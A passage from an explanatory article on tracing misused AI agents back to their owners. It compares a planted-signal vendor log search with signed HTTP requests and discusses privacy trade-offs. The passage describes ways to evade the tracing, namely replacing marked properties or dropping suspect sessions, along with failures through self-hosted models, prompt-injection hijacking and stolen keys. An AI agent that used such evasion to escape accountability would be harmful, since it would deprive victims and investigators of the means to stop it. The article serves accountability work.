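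This argument is weakest for communication agents, the kind most likely to be used for fraud. Targeted replacement hid about four in five of the marked conversations under the 3-of-5 rule, and the researchers did not measure how much it impaired the agent at that setting. With nine properties, the search still found 84.7 per cent of conversations after replacement. But the threshold in that test was probably looser than 4 of 9, and wrong matches more common, because the search had found 100 per cent of conversations before replacement, compared with 99.4 per cent under a 4-of-9 rule.

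An attacker who knows the list and the rule can take the more drastic step of dropping every session that contains enough listed properties to risk a match. The attacker doesn't know which properties the authorised party chose, so this also discards a lot of harmless material. It meant dropping 84.0 per cent of unmarked conversations under the 6-of-9 rule and, for web agents, 45.9 per cent of unmarked pages under a 6-of-7 rule. A fraudster with thousands of potential victims might accept even the 84 per cent loss, but an agent that has to break into one particular company could not do its job if it ignored half of what it reads there.

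### Where the protocol fails

If the owner runs the model on their own computers, no vendor has a log to search, and Chocron and colleagues exclude this case. They do cover open models that a hosting company runs for customers. They expect most capable agents to remain traceable, because vendors' models are the strongest and the easiest to use, and they cite two hacking campaigns that relied on such models. But open models keep improving, and a criminal who learns that police can trace hosted models has a new reason to run their own.

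The protocol depends on the vendor searching honestly. A vendor abroad may ignore the request. In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, the vendor was also the agent's owner, so it would have been looking for evidence against itself. An empty result is hard to interpret because the agent may have run on a different vendor's model or on its owner's computer, a filter may have removed the signal, or the vendor may not have looked properly.

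Vendors keep logs for a limited time, and they can search for exact text as long as the logs exist. The proposed method for meaning-based signals keeps the data its classifier needs for only a short time, so a victim who noticed an intrusion after 54 days would probably have to rely on exact text.

A match identifies an account, which may belong to the wrong person. If someone hijacked the agent with a prompt injection, or is using a stolen key to the vendor's service, the account holder is another victim. The vendor can still stop the agent, but investigators then need the audit trail behind the account to work out who caused the harm.

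A more general objection is privacy. In a meaning-based search, software classifies the private conversations of everyone who was using the service at the time, and each wrong match may lead a member of staff to read one. The vendor does protect users by running the search itself and not showing unrelated sessions to the authorised party. Chocron and colleagues also want vendors to verify, limit and record requests, and to review matches before acting on them.

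Those rules matter because the method can trace any reader, not just criminals. A government that wanted to know who was reading a banned article could put a unique phrase in a copy of it and ask vendors which customers' assistants had summarised that copy. Each vendor would see a case number or phrase and a time window, and would have to rely on the authority's stated reason for asking. Requiring a court order in each case would reduce this risk, but would slow down a search whose value depends partly on speed.

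### Agents that identify themselves

Tracing an agent would be simpler if its requests identified its owner. An agent can include a name in each web request, but anyone can copy a name, so a signature is stronger evidence. Under the internet standard for HTTP Message Signatures, an agent's operator signs parts of each request, and the website checks the signature against a key that the operator has published. If the company's suppliers signed their agents' requests, the company could tell from the first upload to its supplier portal which supplier was responsible, without asking a vendor or searching anyone's conversations.

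Signatures also help when an honest owner's agent goes wrong. A hijacked agent that still sends its requests through its owner's software will sign them, so the website's operator can tell whom to contact. If OpenAI had signed its research agents' requests, the Medicare portal's log for 18 June could have contained the company's name. Somebody at Services Australia would still have had to check the log and find the break-in, but they would not then have needed to wait for an email to learn whose agent it was.

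A fraudster won't sign requests, or will sign them with a key registered under a false name. A website that refused all unsigned requests would also block people, whose browsers don't normally sign theirs. It may not be able to exempt only people, because agents controlling an ordinary browser can look much like a person at the level of the connection, as Fayolle and colleagues found. Refusing unsigned requests is more practical on a portal where every visitor already has an account, such as the supplier portal, than on a public website. A thief who copies the signing key can also make requests in the owner's name, much as the Drift intruder did with stolen tokens.

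Chocron and colleagues present it as an advantage that their protocol does not require every agent to be registered or to reveal its owner continuously. Someone who uses an agent to read about an illness may have good reason not to sign every request. Under the protocol, that person stays anonymous to the website unless an authorised party asks a vendor about a particular incident. Signatures tell the website who is responsible at every visit, but they do not require any outsider to have access to the vendor's logs.

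| | Signed requests | Planted signal |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part | The agent's owner and the website | The model vendor and an authorised party |
| When the website can learn the owner | At the first request | After a search, and possibly a court order |
| Owner who hides | Does not sign | Traceable if the model is hosted and the signal survives |
| Owner who runs their own model | Identified if they sign | Not traceable |
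| Who loses privacy | Owners who sign, at every site they visit | Customers whose sessions fall within the search |

A company can use both. It could give signed agents more access to the supplier portal to encourage suppliers to sign, and put a new reference number in every response so that investigators could search for it if an unsigned visitor caused harm.
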